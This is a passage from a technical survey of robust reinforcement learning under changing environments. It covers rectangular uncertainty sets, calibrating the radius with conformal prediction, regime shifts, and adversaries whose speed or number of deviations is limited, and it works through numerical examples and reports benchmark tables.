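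Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) reach the same diagnosis in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They examined 36 combinations of what the agent and nature may remember, the shape of the uncertainty set, and whether the agent may randomise. For each, they asked whether the optimal guarantee satisfies a robust Bellman equation, which dynamic programming needs in order to work. In the five cases where it does not, the agent can adapt to the time or to past events in a way that nature cannot, and either nature's set may be non-convex or the agent is not allowed to randomise. They trace these failures to the agent's ability to learn about nature, and dynamic programming works when there is nothing useful to learn.

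Wang and colleagues construct a learning policy for an agent with memory that faces a fixed kernel, and its guarantee approaches the best possible as the horizon grows. A longer horizon helps because the first guess affects a smaller share of the return. In the two-bridge example, that guess loses about 10 per cent of the attainable return at $\gamma=0.9$ but only 1 per cent at $\gamma=0.99$.

### When nature has to commit first

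If nature chooses before it sees the current state, the links between states can matter again. Rectangular sets have no such links, so the timing of nature's choice makes no difference for them. Grand-Clément gives two examples of other sets where it does.

In one example, there are two states, and the agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. The set contains a kernel that sends the agent to the first state from anywhere, a kernel that sends it to the second, and all mixtures of the two. Nature can alternate between the two pure kernels, which keeps the agent moving and its return at 0. At $\gamma=0.9$, the worst fixed kernel still leaves the agent about 5 out of a possible 10. Here nature does gain from changing the kernel, so a planner who expects a fixed kernel but computes against a changing one gets a guarantee of 0 instead of about 5.

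The other example shows that the best policy may depend on time. The agent starts in one of two states, and nature doesn't know which. After the first step, nature can work out the current state from the previous one, since all transitions are deterministic. The best policy picks one action with probability 5/8 at the first step and 1/2 from then on, and guarantees 5/16. The best stationary policy picks it with probability 3/5 throughout and guarantees 3/10. This is only 4 per cent less, but it shows that the simple result doesn't extend to this case.

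Nature's problem also becomes much harder, because nature has to act on beliefs about which state the agent is in. Finding the worst case for a stationary policy is then a partially observable MDP, a well-studied kind of problem.

### Training against change when the real kernel is fixed

Most users of robust reinforcement learning expect the kernel to be closer to fixed. For example, a robot's mass differs from the simulator's but doesn't change from one step to the next. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, point out that most deep robust reinforcement learning still builds on the time-varying model, because the fixed-kernel problem is harder in general.

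The usual justification is the equivalence that Iyengar first proved for stationary policies. In *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Hwang and Hong (2023) raise the objection that in most practical settings the environment differs from training in some unpredictable way but stays fixed during an episode. They answer that an optimal policy for the time-varying model is also optimal for the fixed one. This is correct for their uncertainty set, which is a product over state-action pairs, even if the agent may use memory. But it concerns only the worst kernel. As in the comparison of the two drivers, it doesn't rule out another policy that has the same guarantee and earns a higher return whenever the real kernel is milder.

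Zouitine and colleagues use the equivalence in the opposite direction, to avoid solving a game against a changing opponent. Their method starts with one kernel and solves it as an ordinary problem. It then searches the set for the fixed kernel under which the resulting policy performs worst, solves that one too, and assigns each action its lowest value under any kernel solved so far. It repeats this until the search finds no kernel under which the policy performs worse than expected. On standard simulated-robot benchmarks the method was competitive with the best existing algorithms, although its values need not converge to the true robust value.

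Zouitine and colleagues' method still produces stationary policies. They distinguish robustness, which means performing acceptably without further training, from resilience, the ability to recover from a change by continuing to learn. Their method aims only at robustness. The driver who switches after a late arrival has a simple form of resilience, which requires at least some memory.

### What a fixed rectangular set offers

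The main advantage of a fixed rectangular set is that planners can solve the problem. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and initial estimates of zero, Grand-Clément's bound implies that 461 sweeps of the robust Bellman update bring every value within 1 of the correct answer, where values can be as high as 100. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the set. As Nilim and El Ghaoui noted, a changing kernel makes the game easier to solve, because nature isn't bound by its earlier choices and the planner can handle each state separately.

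Each sweep can be cheap as well. Hwang and Hong use a set in which the next state follows the nominal model with probability $1-R$ and is otherwise the worst neighbouring state, where neighbours are the states that the nominal model can reach in one step under some action. Written for rewards, the update for a state and action is

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\Big[(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V]+R\min_{s'\in\mathcal{N}_s}V(s')\Big],$$

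where $\mathcal{N}_s$ is the set of neighbours. The only extra work is to find the lowest value among them. The restriction also keeps the adversary plausible: a gust can push a drone to a nearby position but not across the map. Hwang and Hong prove that their learning algorithm converges as fast as Q-learning, the standard method for learning action values from individual transitions.

The resulting policies are easy to store and inspect. A single stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, and if the set is a product over state-action pairs, that policy can also be deterministic. Determinism matters in fields such as medicine, where a doctor would struggle to explain why a treatment depended on a random number. If the set is a product over states only, the optimal policy may need randomisation, as in the example of the coin-tossing van.

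The guarantee holds for every sequence of kernels inside the set, including sequences that react to what the agent has done. An operator therefore doesn't have to detect a change, estimate when it happened or retrain the policy. The guarantee also helps when the environment only seems to change. If the van's model omits the weather, for instance, the odds at the bridges will appear to shift for no reason. As Wang and colleagues explain, hidden variables can make the next state depend on past events that the model leaves out, and an adversary that may use the whole history covers such cases.

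These advantages matter most when the environment can change between visits to the same state, when the agent has too little data to learn from, or when it cannot undo a wrong guess. They matter least when the environment stays the same for thousands of steps and gives clear feedback on each one.

### What planners lose without rectangularity

A less cautious set would keep the links between states, but finding its worst kernel is NP-hard. The proof that Grand-Clément presents can be pictured with an agent that makes no decisions, moves between towns along a given road map and earns 1 each time it is at home. Nature chooses the transition probabilities under one constraint that links the towns, which is that the probabilities of entering each town must add up to one, just as the probabilities of leaving it do. Without this constraint, nature could solve its problem one town at a time. Nature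 minimizes the agent's return by making the trip away from home as long as possible, and the longest possible trip is a tour that visits every other town exactly once. Deciding whether a road map has such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

Even when the set contains only two fixed kernels, finding the best policy for the worse of the two is NP-hard in general. The best policy may also need to depend on the whole history, and there may be no policy that is best for every starting distribution.

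Grand-Clément also proves a converse. Dynamic programming gives the right answer for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is rectangular over states, at least after the planner adds all mixtures of the set's kernels. A cleverer dynamic programming algorithm therefore won't remove the problem. However, several non-rectangular sets remain manageable for narrower classes of problems, such as those in which the reward doesn't depend on the next state.

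Links across time raise the same difficulty as links across states. If the planner knows that the danger in the absorbing-state example will end after ten steps, it only needs to track the time, using one uncertainty set for the first ten steps and another afterwards. If the ten dangerous steps can come at any time, what nature may do now depends on what it has already done, so the current state no longer contains all the information the planner needs.

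## One radius for stable and unstable periods

Keeping track of past changes makes planning hard, so planners usually use a single radius, chosen before the agent starts acting. When the data come from both stable and unstable periods, the range of plausible kernels differs from day to day, but the radius stays the same.

### Where the number comes from

Sometimes an expert sets the radius. The expert may know that a robot's load varies by at most two kilograms or that a supplier is never more than a week late. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) acknowledges that choosing an uncertainty set takes some prior knowledge of both the nominal dynamics and the likely shift.

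Expert knowledge can be difficult to turn into a radius. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, discuss a warehouse planner who knows how far the true rate of orders may lie from the simulator's rate. If orders follow a Poisson distribution, a rise from 1 order a day to 2 corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.39, while a rise from 100 to 101 corresponds to about 0.005. The planner's bound is one extra order a day in both cases, but the radius is almost 80 times larger in the first.

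If seasons, promotions or supplier failures can change the dynamics, Li and colleagues write, the radius is "not identified by N alone", where N is the number of observed transitions. They propose dropping the radius in such cases. The planner instead names a few regimes, such as low, normal and peak demand, builds a transition kernel for each and uses mixtures of these kernels as the uncertainty set. The more the regimes differ, the wider the set. A warehouse manager can check a size chosen this way, but if the set allows every mixture, it still includes peak demand on every day of the low season.

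A planner with a record of past predictions can instead measure how wrong the model has been and set the radius at a high quantile of the errors, for example the value that 90 per cent of them stay below. Conformal prediction is a refinement of this idea that comes with a guarantee. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty*, use the common "split" version. The planner sets aside $M$ examples that played no part in training, computes the model's error on each, sorts the errors and takes the one at position

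$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the desired coverage. With 99 examples and a target of 90 per cent, this is the 90th smallest error. The resulting set contains the next outcome with a probability between 90 and 91 per cent, however poor the model is. The guarantee covers outcomes rather than the transition kernel, which nobody observes directly. It also requires the examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely.

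The last common method is to tune the radius on return, without considering coverage. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a sweep of the radius from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{4}$. As the radius grew, performance on new data improved at first, then worsened for several controllers as they became too cautious. The best radius depends on the true distribution, so in practice planners have to estimate it on held-out data.

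The best radius depends on the conditions in the data used to choose it. In Xie and colleagues' cancer simulator, for instance, the best training radius was 0.1 when the tumour varied at random and 0.5 against the strongest adversary.

### Coverage on average and coverage after a change

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which means that the prediction set contains the truth with the chosen probability on average over all situations. Conditional coverage is stronger because it requires that probability to hold in each situation, both on a quiet day and on the day after a change. A quantile pooled over all the data guarantees only marginal coverage.

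Suppose that the periods just after changes take up a share $w$ of the time. Overall coverage is then

$$C=(1-w)\,C_{\text{stable}}+w\,C_{\text{change}}.$$

With $w=0.1$, an overall coverage of 90 per cent can mean 90 per cent both in stable periods and after a change, or 100 per cent in stable periods and zero after a change.

A pooled quantile tends to produce the second pattern, because errors are usually largest after a change. Suppose that 90 of 99 held-out errors come from stable periods and are all below 0.05, while the other 9 come from periods just after a change and are all above 0.3. For a 90 per cent target, the radius is the 90th smallest error, which is the largest stable one and therefore below 0.05. The set then covers all 90 stable examples but none of the 9 that follow a change.

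Raising the target to 95 per cent sets the radius at the 95th smallest error, which is the fifth smallest of the nine large errors. The radius rises to more than 0.3, which is at least six times what any stable example needed but still too small to cover four of the nine changes.

The formula also implies that a high overall target guarantees little coverage after a change when changes are rare. Coverage after a change must be above zero only if the target exceeds $1-w$. If periods affected by a change make up 1 per cent of the time, the set can meet a 99 per cent target even if it fails throughout those periods.

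### Two risky routes and a safe one

A small example shows how much this can reduce reward. A driver has two risky routes, and exactly one is good at any time. A trip succeeds with probability 0.95 on the good route and 0.55 on the bad one. The reward is 1 for success and −3 for failure, so the average reward is 0.8 on the good route and −0.8 on the bad one. A safe route always gives a reward of 0.2. The driver can watch both risky routes on traffic cameras without using them. Over 100 steps, the nominal model is right about which route is good on 90 and out of date on 10.

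With a total variation radius of $\rho$, nature can lower the success probability of the favoured route to $0.95-\rho$. Its worst-case value is therefore

$$(0.95-\rho)-3(0.05+\rho)=0.8-4\rho,$$

which falls to 0.2, the value of the safe route, at $\rho=0.15$. A planner with a smaller radius always takes the risky route, and a planner with a larger one always plays safe.

| Planner | 90 steps with the right model | 10 steps with an outdated model | Total |
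|---|---|---|---|
| Radius below 0.15 | 72 | −8 | 64 |
| Radius above 0.15 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Switches between the two radii without error | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Always knows the good route | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The dynamic regret, measured against the last row, is 16 for the small radius and 60 for the large one. Perfect switching reduces it to 6. No choice of radius can recover the remaining 6 points, because the driver can gain them only by correcting the nominal model.

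Coverage does not help in choosing between the two fixed radii, 0.1 and 0.3. The good and bad routes are 0.4 apart in total variation, so an uncertainty set with any radius below 0.4 contains the true kernel on exactly 90 of the 100 steps. Both radii therefore have 90 per cent coverage, but the radius of 0.1 earns 64 and the radius of 0.3 earns 20.

Tuning on return picks the small radius. That is the right choice if only the total return matters, but the small radius loses 8 on the ten outdated steps. The choice also depends on how common such steps are. If the model is out of date on $m$ steps in 100, the small radius earns $80-1.6m$ and the large one still earns 20, so the large one is better once $m$ exceeds 37.5. A planner who tunes the radius on a year with few outdated steps may therefore choose the wrong radius for a year with many.

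Real switching is never perfect. Suppose that the planner keeps taking the outdated route for $d$ steps before it notices the change, and plays safe needlessly on $f$ steps while the model is right. Each step of delay costs 1, the difference between 0.2 and −0.8. Each needlessly cautious step costs 0.6. The total is

$$74-d-0.6f.$$

Adapting beats the best fixed radius only if $d+0.6f$ is less than 10, where $d$ is the delay in steps and $f$ is the number of needlessly cautious steps. With a delay of three steps, for example, the planner must be needlessly cautious for at most 11 steps out of 90.

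Adapting the radius helps only when changes last longer than the planner takes to detect them. If the ten outdated steps form one block and the planner needs two steps to notice, it loses 2 points to delay and earns 72. If they come as five separate blocks of two steps, the same planner notices each change just as it ends and earns at most 64, no more than with the small fixed radius.

The allowance for false alarms is small as well. If the two routes succeed and fail independently, the clearest sign of a swap is a step on which the trusted route fails and the other succeeds. This happens with probability $0.45\times0.95\approx0.43$ after a swap and $0.05\times0.55\approx0.03$ when the model is right. A planner that turns cautious at the first such sign takes about 2.3 steps to react to a swap and averages about 2.5 false alarms in the 90 stable steps. The delay uses up 2.3 of the 10 points,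 leaving enough for about 13 cautious steps, or roughly five per false alarm. However, a planner that relaxes after five steps may go back to the bad route while the swap is still in force.

### One calibrated radius under constant conditions

A single radius can work well if conditions in use resemble those in the calibration data. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) apply conformal calibration to a robot that plans with a world model, a neural network that predicts the robot's next camera images in compressed form. Their uncertainty set allows any prediction within a fixed Kullback–Leibler radius of the model's own, but excludes images unlike any in the training data. They then use reinforcement learning to train a safety filter against the worst prediction in the set. The filter overrides the robot's planned action when that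 action could lead to failure.

Steps within one run depend on each other and are not exchangeable, so Seo and Bajcsy calibrate on whole runs. For each held-out run, they record the largest divergence between the model's prediction and what the next image implied, then set the radius at a high quantile of these maxima. If a new run is exchangeable with the old ones, then with the chosen probability the radius is large enough at every step of that run.

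The method was tested on a simulated car that has to avoid a circular obstacle. In one version the steering reverses at random, and in the other small random pushes move the car sideways or along its path. The tests also covered half and double the calibrated radius. The table gives the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as safe, and the share of safe states that it classified as unsafe.

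| Radius | Steering reversals: unsafe states missed | Steering reversals: safe states rejected | Random pushes: unsafe states missed | Random pushes: safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 13.6% | 1.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Double | 2.2% | 12.6% | 0.7% | 73.3% |

Halving the calibrated radius gives too little protection, and doubling it makes the filter too conservative. With random pushes, the filter rejects almost three quarters of the safe states when the radius is doubled. So the range of good radii can be narrow, and calibration found a value inside it.

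The same approach also worked in a harder simulation, in which a robot arm slides one block onto another. The block's mass, friction and bounciness varied from run to run. With the filter, one task policy's success rate rose from 44 to 73 per cent, and its failure rate fell from 54 to 19 per cent.

In all these tests, the disturbances follow the same rule during calibration and in use. If the car's steering became more erratic halfway through, the calibrated radius could be too small, like the halved one in the table. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that their guarantee is marginal and may weaken under distribution shift, and suggest calibration that depends on the current input.

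### Splitting the data by time

Yeh and colleagues show how coverage changes when the future differs from the past. Their main task is to schedule a grid battery for the next 24 hours under uncertain electricity prices. When they split the days into training and test sets at random, all their methods came close to the target coverage. On a synthetic portfolio task with a 90 per cent target, the nine methods also came close, covering between 88.5 and 91.2 per cent.

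They then trained the battery models on the first 80 per cent of days and tested them on the last 20 per cent, as an operator would have to. Coverage no longer matched the target. The more flexible sets, which had elliptical or freely learned shapes, tended to do worse than simple boxes, and Yeh and colleagues suspect that these shapes fit the earlier period too closely. A random split therefore makes a calibrated set look more reliable than it would be in use, because it spreads the days of every unusual week across both the training and test data.

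The test is limited evidence about radii because the operator makes one plan a day and learns no policy, and because an average over the last fifth of the days doesn't show whether the misses cluster around particular changes. Even with poorer coverage, models that Yeh and colleagues trained directly on the cost of the decisions still produced cheaper schedules than models trained only to predict prices.

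### Whether past data reveal how turbulent the future will be

In the two-route example, the better fixed radius depends on how often the model will be out of date. In *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, Poudel (2026) asked a related question about stock markets, namely whether past data reveal how much of the future will be a crisis. The study uses supervised models to predict whether a stock index will rise or fall the next day, and it has no agent, policy or uncertainty set.

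Poudel divides time into a calm and a crisis regime. If a model's error rate is $R_{\text{calm}}$ in one and $R_{\text{crisis}}$ in the other, and the share of crisis days changes from $\pi_{\text{train}}$ to $\pi_{\text{future}}$, the average error changes by

$$(\pi_{\text{future}}-\pi_{\text{train}})\,(R_{\text{crisis}}-R_{\text{calm}}).$$

The gap disappears if the mix of regimes stays the same or if the model does equally well in both regimes. Poudel's "penalty" estimates the size of this gap. It keeps the size of the change in crisis share but replaces the difference in error rates with a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two regimes apart.

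The data cover ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. A statistical model used returns and recent volatility to label each day as calm or crisis. Five kinds of predictor were trained on eight years at a time and tested on the following two, which gave 84 windows. When Poudel computed the penalty using the actual share of crisis days in the two test years, its rank correlation with the gap was 0.729. When the penalty used only training data, the correlation was 0.084, and its confidence interval included zero.

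The high figure is less impressive because Poudel computes both the penalty and the actual gap from the realised crisis share, so the two ought to move together. The low figure is more informative, but it comes from a weak forecast. The training-only penalty replaces the future crisis share with the estimated probability that a calm day is followed by a crisis day. That probability differs from the share of a two-year window spent in crisis, and a more accurate forecast might do better.

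Still, the result is a reason not to choose a fixed radius from historical averages. Eight years of daily prices contain some 2,000 observations but few crises, and any estimate of how often crises will recur depends on those few. Poudel also proves that if the training data contain no crisis, some of the error remains however much calm data is added.

Recognising the current regime seems much easier than forecasting the mix of regimes. Poudel's classifier scored 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Part of that score comes from volatility, which helped define the regimes and is also one of the classifier's inputs. The result still favours methods that respond to current conditions, such as margins that grow after failed predictions. However, *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) reports that a policy that infers which regime it is in, and assumes that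 regime is fixed, can lose its robustness as that inference becomes more certain.

### A fixed radius tested by market regime

*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) replaces the fixed Wasserstein radius with one that a neural network sets each day from recent returns and volatility. The network learns to approximate the 90 per cent quantile of forecast errors under current conditions, so the target is conditional coverage.

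Guo tested the learned radius on a daily portfolio of 20 American stocks and compared it with a fixed radius that had done well on validation data. Both used the same forecasting model. The table shows annualised returns in four kinds of market, each with 129 test days.

| Market | Fixed radius (35.4) | Learned radius | Average learned radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low volatility | 44.1% | 40.9% | 23.5 |
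| High volatility | 22.4% | 22.7% | 25.3 |
| Falling from a peak | 51.0% | 51.7% | 25.1 |
| Recovery | 7.0% | 7.2% | 24.1 |

Over the whole test period, the fixed radius earned 27.5 per cent a year and the learned one 26.3. The fixed radius did better in calm markets, where it was expected to be too cautious. In the other three market conditions, the learned radius led by less than one percentage point, a difference too small to mean much over 129 days.

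This result favours a well-tuned fixed radius, but it is not a strong test of adaptation. The learned radius averaged between 23.5 and 25.3 in each of the four markets, so Guo in effect compared two nearly constant radii, one about 30 per cent smaller than the other. The learned set also covered only 75.5 per cent of outcomes instead of the intended 90. Guo notes that the results come from one split of the data and one group of stocks.

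A direct test would run a robust reinforcement learning agent with several fixed radii through stable periods and sudden changes, and report the return separately for the stable periods and for the steps after each change. Seo and Bajcsy measure both errors but keep the regime fixed. Guo separates calm from turbulent periods, but the problem has no transition kernel to learn. *BAPR* (2026), a robust reinforcement learning method for continuous control, is designed for non-stationary environments, where both errors can occur.

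## Limiting how fast or how often the environment may move

With a fixed uncertainty set, the planner has to treat every kernel in the set as possible at the next step. Many environments change slowly, however. A robot's joints wear out over weeks and traffic builds up over an hour, so the next kernel should be close to the current one. The planner can account for this by keeping the full range of kernels but limiting how far the kernel can move in one step. The effective uncertainty set is then a small ball around the current kernel, re-centered as the kernel changes.

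### A danger that can only rise slowly

In the absorbing-state example, allowing the danger to be anywhere between 0 and 0.05 gave a guarantee of about 17 out of 100. Suppose instead that the danger is 0 now and can rise by at most $L=0.001$ per step. In the worst case, it rises for 50 steps and then stays at 0.05, which gives a guarantee of about 32. With $L=0.0001$, the guarantee is about 66.

The agent gains more if it can observe the current danger and switch permanently to the safe option, worth 50. With the static set, it switches immediately, because staying guarantees only 17. With the limit of 0.001, it can stay until the danger reaches 0.01 before switching. This raises the guarantee only from 50 to about 52, but if the danger never appears, the agent collects the full 100, twice what it gets by switching immediately.

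The benefit of these limits depends on the agent knowing the current danger. Otherwise, the danger could start at 0.05 and stay there without exceeding any speed limit.

### Searching ahead with a growing set

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that knows the current kernel and rewards, which they call a snapshot, but not how these will change. A glider pilot, for example, may know the air currents now without being able to predict them. Their Lipschitz condition limits the speed of change for every state and action:

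$$W_1\big(p_t(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p_{t'}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le L_p\,|t-t'|.$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, and $L_p$ is the largest distance the kernel can move in one step. A similar constant, $L_r$, limits how much the rewards can change in one step. Since the expected reward depends on both the kernel and the rewards, it can change by up to $L_R=L_p+L_r$ per step.

The kernel $k$ steps from now must therefore lie within $kL_p$ of the present one. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree-Search (RATS), plans against this growing set:

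1. Starting from the current state, the agent builds a tree of every action and every possible next state, down to a fixed depth.
2. At the ends of the branches, it estimates the remaining value. One option is to take the value of a simple policy under the current snapshot and subtract $kL_R/(1-\gamma)$, the most that the value can have fallen by then.
3. The agent then works back towards the root. For each action $k$ steps ahead, it lowers the reward by $kL_R$ and looks for the worst kernel within $kL_p$ of the snapshot. For each state, it keeps the action with the highest resulting value.
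4. It takes the best first action, obtains a new snapshot and builds a new tree.

At the root, $k=0$, so the agent treats the current model as exact for its next move and is more cautious about later ones. After each real step, the set shrinks back to a single point at the new snapshot.

RATS simplifies the problem by limiting each future kernel's distance from the current snapshot but not from the kernel one step earlier. The kernel can therefore be $3L_p$ from the snapshot in one direction at the third step and $4L_p$ away in the opposite direction at the fourth, a move of up to $7L_p$ in a single step. This can make the plan more cautious than the Lipschitz condition requires, but it lets the agent solve each node of the tree separately.

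To find the worst kernel quickly, RATS mixes the snapshot with a distribution that puts all its probability on the worst next state, giving that distribution as much weight as the radius allows. The result isn't always the exact minimum, although Lecarpentier and Rachelson present it as such. For the walking robot's long stride, with steady and fallen two units apart and a radius of 0.1, the formula gives an average next value of 7.69, while the true Wasserstein minimum is 7.60. The formula takes probability from both steady and stumbling, but taking it only from stumbling would lower the average more for the same distance. So the computed guarantee can be slightly too high.

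The larger practical problem is the size of the tree. With four actions and ten possible next states, a tree of depth six has about 4 billion end points, and the agent must build a new one at every step. Lecarpentier and Rachelson acknowledge that RATS is computationally intensive.

The test used a small grid with a start in the middle and a goal on each side. Reaching either goal gives a reward of 1, while falling into a hole gives $-1$ and ends the episode. The right-hand goal is closer, but slipping on the way there is riskier. At first every move works as intended. Later, an agent moving left or right may slip up or down, each with a probability that rises to as much as 0.45. A parameter $\epsilon$ determines which side becomes slippery. Only the left does at $\epsilon=0$, only the right at $\epsilon=1$, and both do to some degree in between.

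A planner that treated each snapshot as permanent always set off to the right. It did well at $\epsilon=0$ and badly at $\epsilon=1$. RATS always set off to the left, and its return varied much less with $\epsilon$. RATS also had the highest average return in the worst 5 per cent of episodes across the three values of $\epsilon$ that Lecarpentier and Rachelson examined in detail. On this measure it beat even a planner given the exact future changes to the grid, because that planner maximised the average over all episodes.

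The experiment supports planning for change over ignoring it. It is weaker evidence on whether a moving set is better than a static one, because no planner in the comparison used a static set. The limit was also loose, with $L_p=1$. If the distance is measured in grid cells, nature can shift all the probability by a whole cell after one step, and the growing set soon contains most of what a static one would.

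### Adding the environment's parameters to the state

The tree grows so fast partly because RATS plans from scratch at every step. A planner can avoid this by computing one policy in advance for every position the environment might be in.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, describe the environment by a short list of numbers $\psi$, such as the mass and length of a pendulum. Each value of $\psi$ determines the whole transition kernel. Nature may change $\psi$ by a vector $b$ at each step, provided that the length of $b$ is at most $L$. The value function then depends on both the ordinary state and the current parameters:

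$$v(s,\psi)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lVert b\rVert\le L}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s',\psi+b)\big],$$

where the policy chooses $a$ and the next state $s'$ follows the kernel for $\psi+b$. Unlike in the ordinary robust update, nature's choice is also the starting point for its next one.

Zouitine and colleagues prove, without assuming rectangularity, that repeated updates converge. The same $\psi$ applies in every state, so a heavier torso stays heavy wherever the robot goes.

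The optimal policy depends on $\psi$, which a real robot usually can't observe. They therefore train three kinds of agent. The "oracle" agent sees the true parameters. The "stacked" agent sees the current state and the previous state and action, because the last transition gives some information about the parameters. The "vanilla" agent sees only the current state.

For the vanilla agent, a policy that depends only on the state may not be optimal, and the updates may not converge. Zouitine and colleagues prove a limit on how fast its robust return can change, but the limit is very weak for long tasks. If the kernel changes by at most $L_P$ per step, with fixed rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound allows the return to change by up to $9{,}900\,L_P$ per step. The return can't exceed 100, so even at $L_P=0.001$ the bound is uninformative after about ten steps.

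### Results on simulated robots

The experiments used five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Three parameters of each robot, such as ground friction and the masses of body parts, could vary over wide ranges, which Zouitine and colleagues rescaled to between 0 and 1. Nature could move $\psi$ by at most $L=0.001$ per step, so moving one parameter across its whole range took a full episode of 1,000 steps.

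They compared these agents with TD3, an ordinary learning algorithm; M2TD3, a robust version of TD3 whose adversary has no speed limit; and domain randomization, which trains on randomly drawn parameters. The time-constrained agents in the table use M2TD3 with the speed limit added. Scores are scaled so that TD3 is 0 and M2TD3 is 1. Each score is an average over the five robots and ten training runs, followed by its standard deviation.

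| Training method | Worst case with slow changes | Worst fixed parameters | Average over fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.63 | 0.00 ± 0.60 | 0.00 ± 0.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 0.58 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| M2TD3, sees parameters | 1.39 ± 0.31 | 1.31 ± 1.01 | 1.40 ± 0.52 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 ± 0.54 | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| Time-constrained, vanilla | 2.90 ± 0.40 | 1.02 ± 0.68 | 2.91 ± 0.73 |
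| Time-constrained, stacked | 2.10 ± 0.55 | 0.58 ± 0.85 | 2.23 ± 0.63 |
| Time-constrained, oracle | 3.07 ± 0.81 | 0.39 ± 0.97 | 3.12 ± 0.45 |

For the first column of scores, Zouitine and colleagues froze each trained agent and trained a new adversary against it for 5 million steps. The vanilla agent scored 2.90, compared with 1.47 for domain randomization. The two kinds of agent that see the parameters give the clearest evidence for the speed limit itself, because they differ only in their training adversary. The one trained with the limit scored 3.07, compared with 1.39 for the one trained without it.

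However, the adversary in this test has the same speed limit as the one in training, so the test favours agents trained with that limit. It measures the benefit of using the right $L$ but doesn't cover cases where $L$ is wrong.

It also seems odd that the vanilla agent, which has the least information, beat the stacked one and nearly matched the oracle. Most of this comes from one robot, a humanoid that has to stand up. The humanoid's scaled scores are also hard to interpret, because the scale puts M2TD3 at 1 even though its unscaled return was slightly below TD3's (102,839 against 104,877). Without the humanoid, the averages are 3.41 for the oracle, 2.98 for the stacked agent, 2.62 for the vanilla agent and 1.62 for domain randomization. The three agents then rank by how much information they have, as expected, and the advantage of the speed limit remains.

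The remaining columns come from tests in which the parameters stayed fixed. Zouitine and colleagues took ten values from each parameter's range and ran every agent on all 1,000 combinations. On average, the time-constrained agents did far better than M2TD3, which suggests that an adversary without a speed limit makes training too pessimistic even for conditions that never change.

In the worst combination, that advantage disappeared. The vanilla agent scored 1.02 and the oracle 0.39, against 1.00 for M2TD3. With standard deviations between 0.68 and 1.01, these differences are too small to rank the three agents. On the four-legged robot, the vanilla agent did more clearly worse than M2TD3, scoring −0.06, no better than ordinary training, against 1. A slow adversary may spend too little of the training at the extremes of the range for the agent to learn about them.

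In further tests, the parameters could move up to 100 times faster than in training, with $L=0.1$. When the parameters moved at random, the vanilla agent's return was 13 per cent higher than domain randomization's on the Walker robot and 52 per cent higher on the Hopper, but 5 per cent lower on the four-legged robot. When they followed a cosine wave, the vanilla agent's return was 20 to 30 per cent higher on four robots and again lower on the four-legged one.

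So the advantage doesn't depend on matching $L$ exactly. But these movements followed a preset rule and weren't chosen to hurt the agent. At $L=0.1$, an adversary could move a parameter across its range in ten steps and leave it there.

A slow adversary can also be dangerous. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) limits both the size of each disturbance and how much it may change between steps. Steady pushes in one direction can unbalance a robot more than alternating left and right pushes, and in the experiments, disturbances limited in this way noticeably affected existing robust policies.

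### After a jump

The agent's guarantee holds only while the environment stays within the speed limit. In the absorbing-state example, suppose the danger jumps from 0 to 0.05 in one step. The agent had stayed because the danger was 0, and its guaranteed return was 52. If it notices the jump after one dangerous step and switches to the safe option, its expected return from the jump onwards is about 48. If it can't see the danger and stays, its expected return is about 17. The planner with the static set had already switched to the safe option and still gets 50.

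The damage depends on how much can go wrong before the agent reacts. If the danger could jump to 0.5, even an agent that switched after one step would expect only about 26. Coverage over 1,000 steps would still be 99.9 per cent if the agent always knew the current kernel.

Raising $L$ to 0.05 would cover the smaller jump, but it would also let nature reach any danger in the original range at the next step. The planner would then switch to the safe option immediately, as it does with the static set. A single speed limit therefore has the same weakness as a single radius when long stable periods alternate with sudden changes.

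None of the robot tests above contains a sudden and lasting change. The tests with fixed parameters partly indicate how the vanilla agent would handle one, because the agent has no memory. After a jump, it behaves as if the new parameters had always been there, though it may be in a difficult position when the jump occurs. Its scores suggest that it would cope well with most new parameters but would have no advantage over M2TD3 under the worst ones.

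### Limiting the number of deviations

In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012), the kernel follows the nominal model except in at most $D$ steps, when it can jump anywhere in the uncertainty set. In the earlier example of a route with two junctions, suppose both are normally clear and $D=1$. Nature can still wait to see where the van is before causing a jam, but it can't jam both junctions on one journey.

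The agent needs to know only one thing about the past, which is how many deviations nature has left. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the value of state $s$ at step $t$ with $d$ deviations remaining. For $d\ge 1$,

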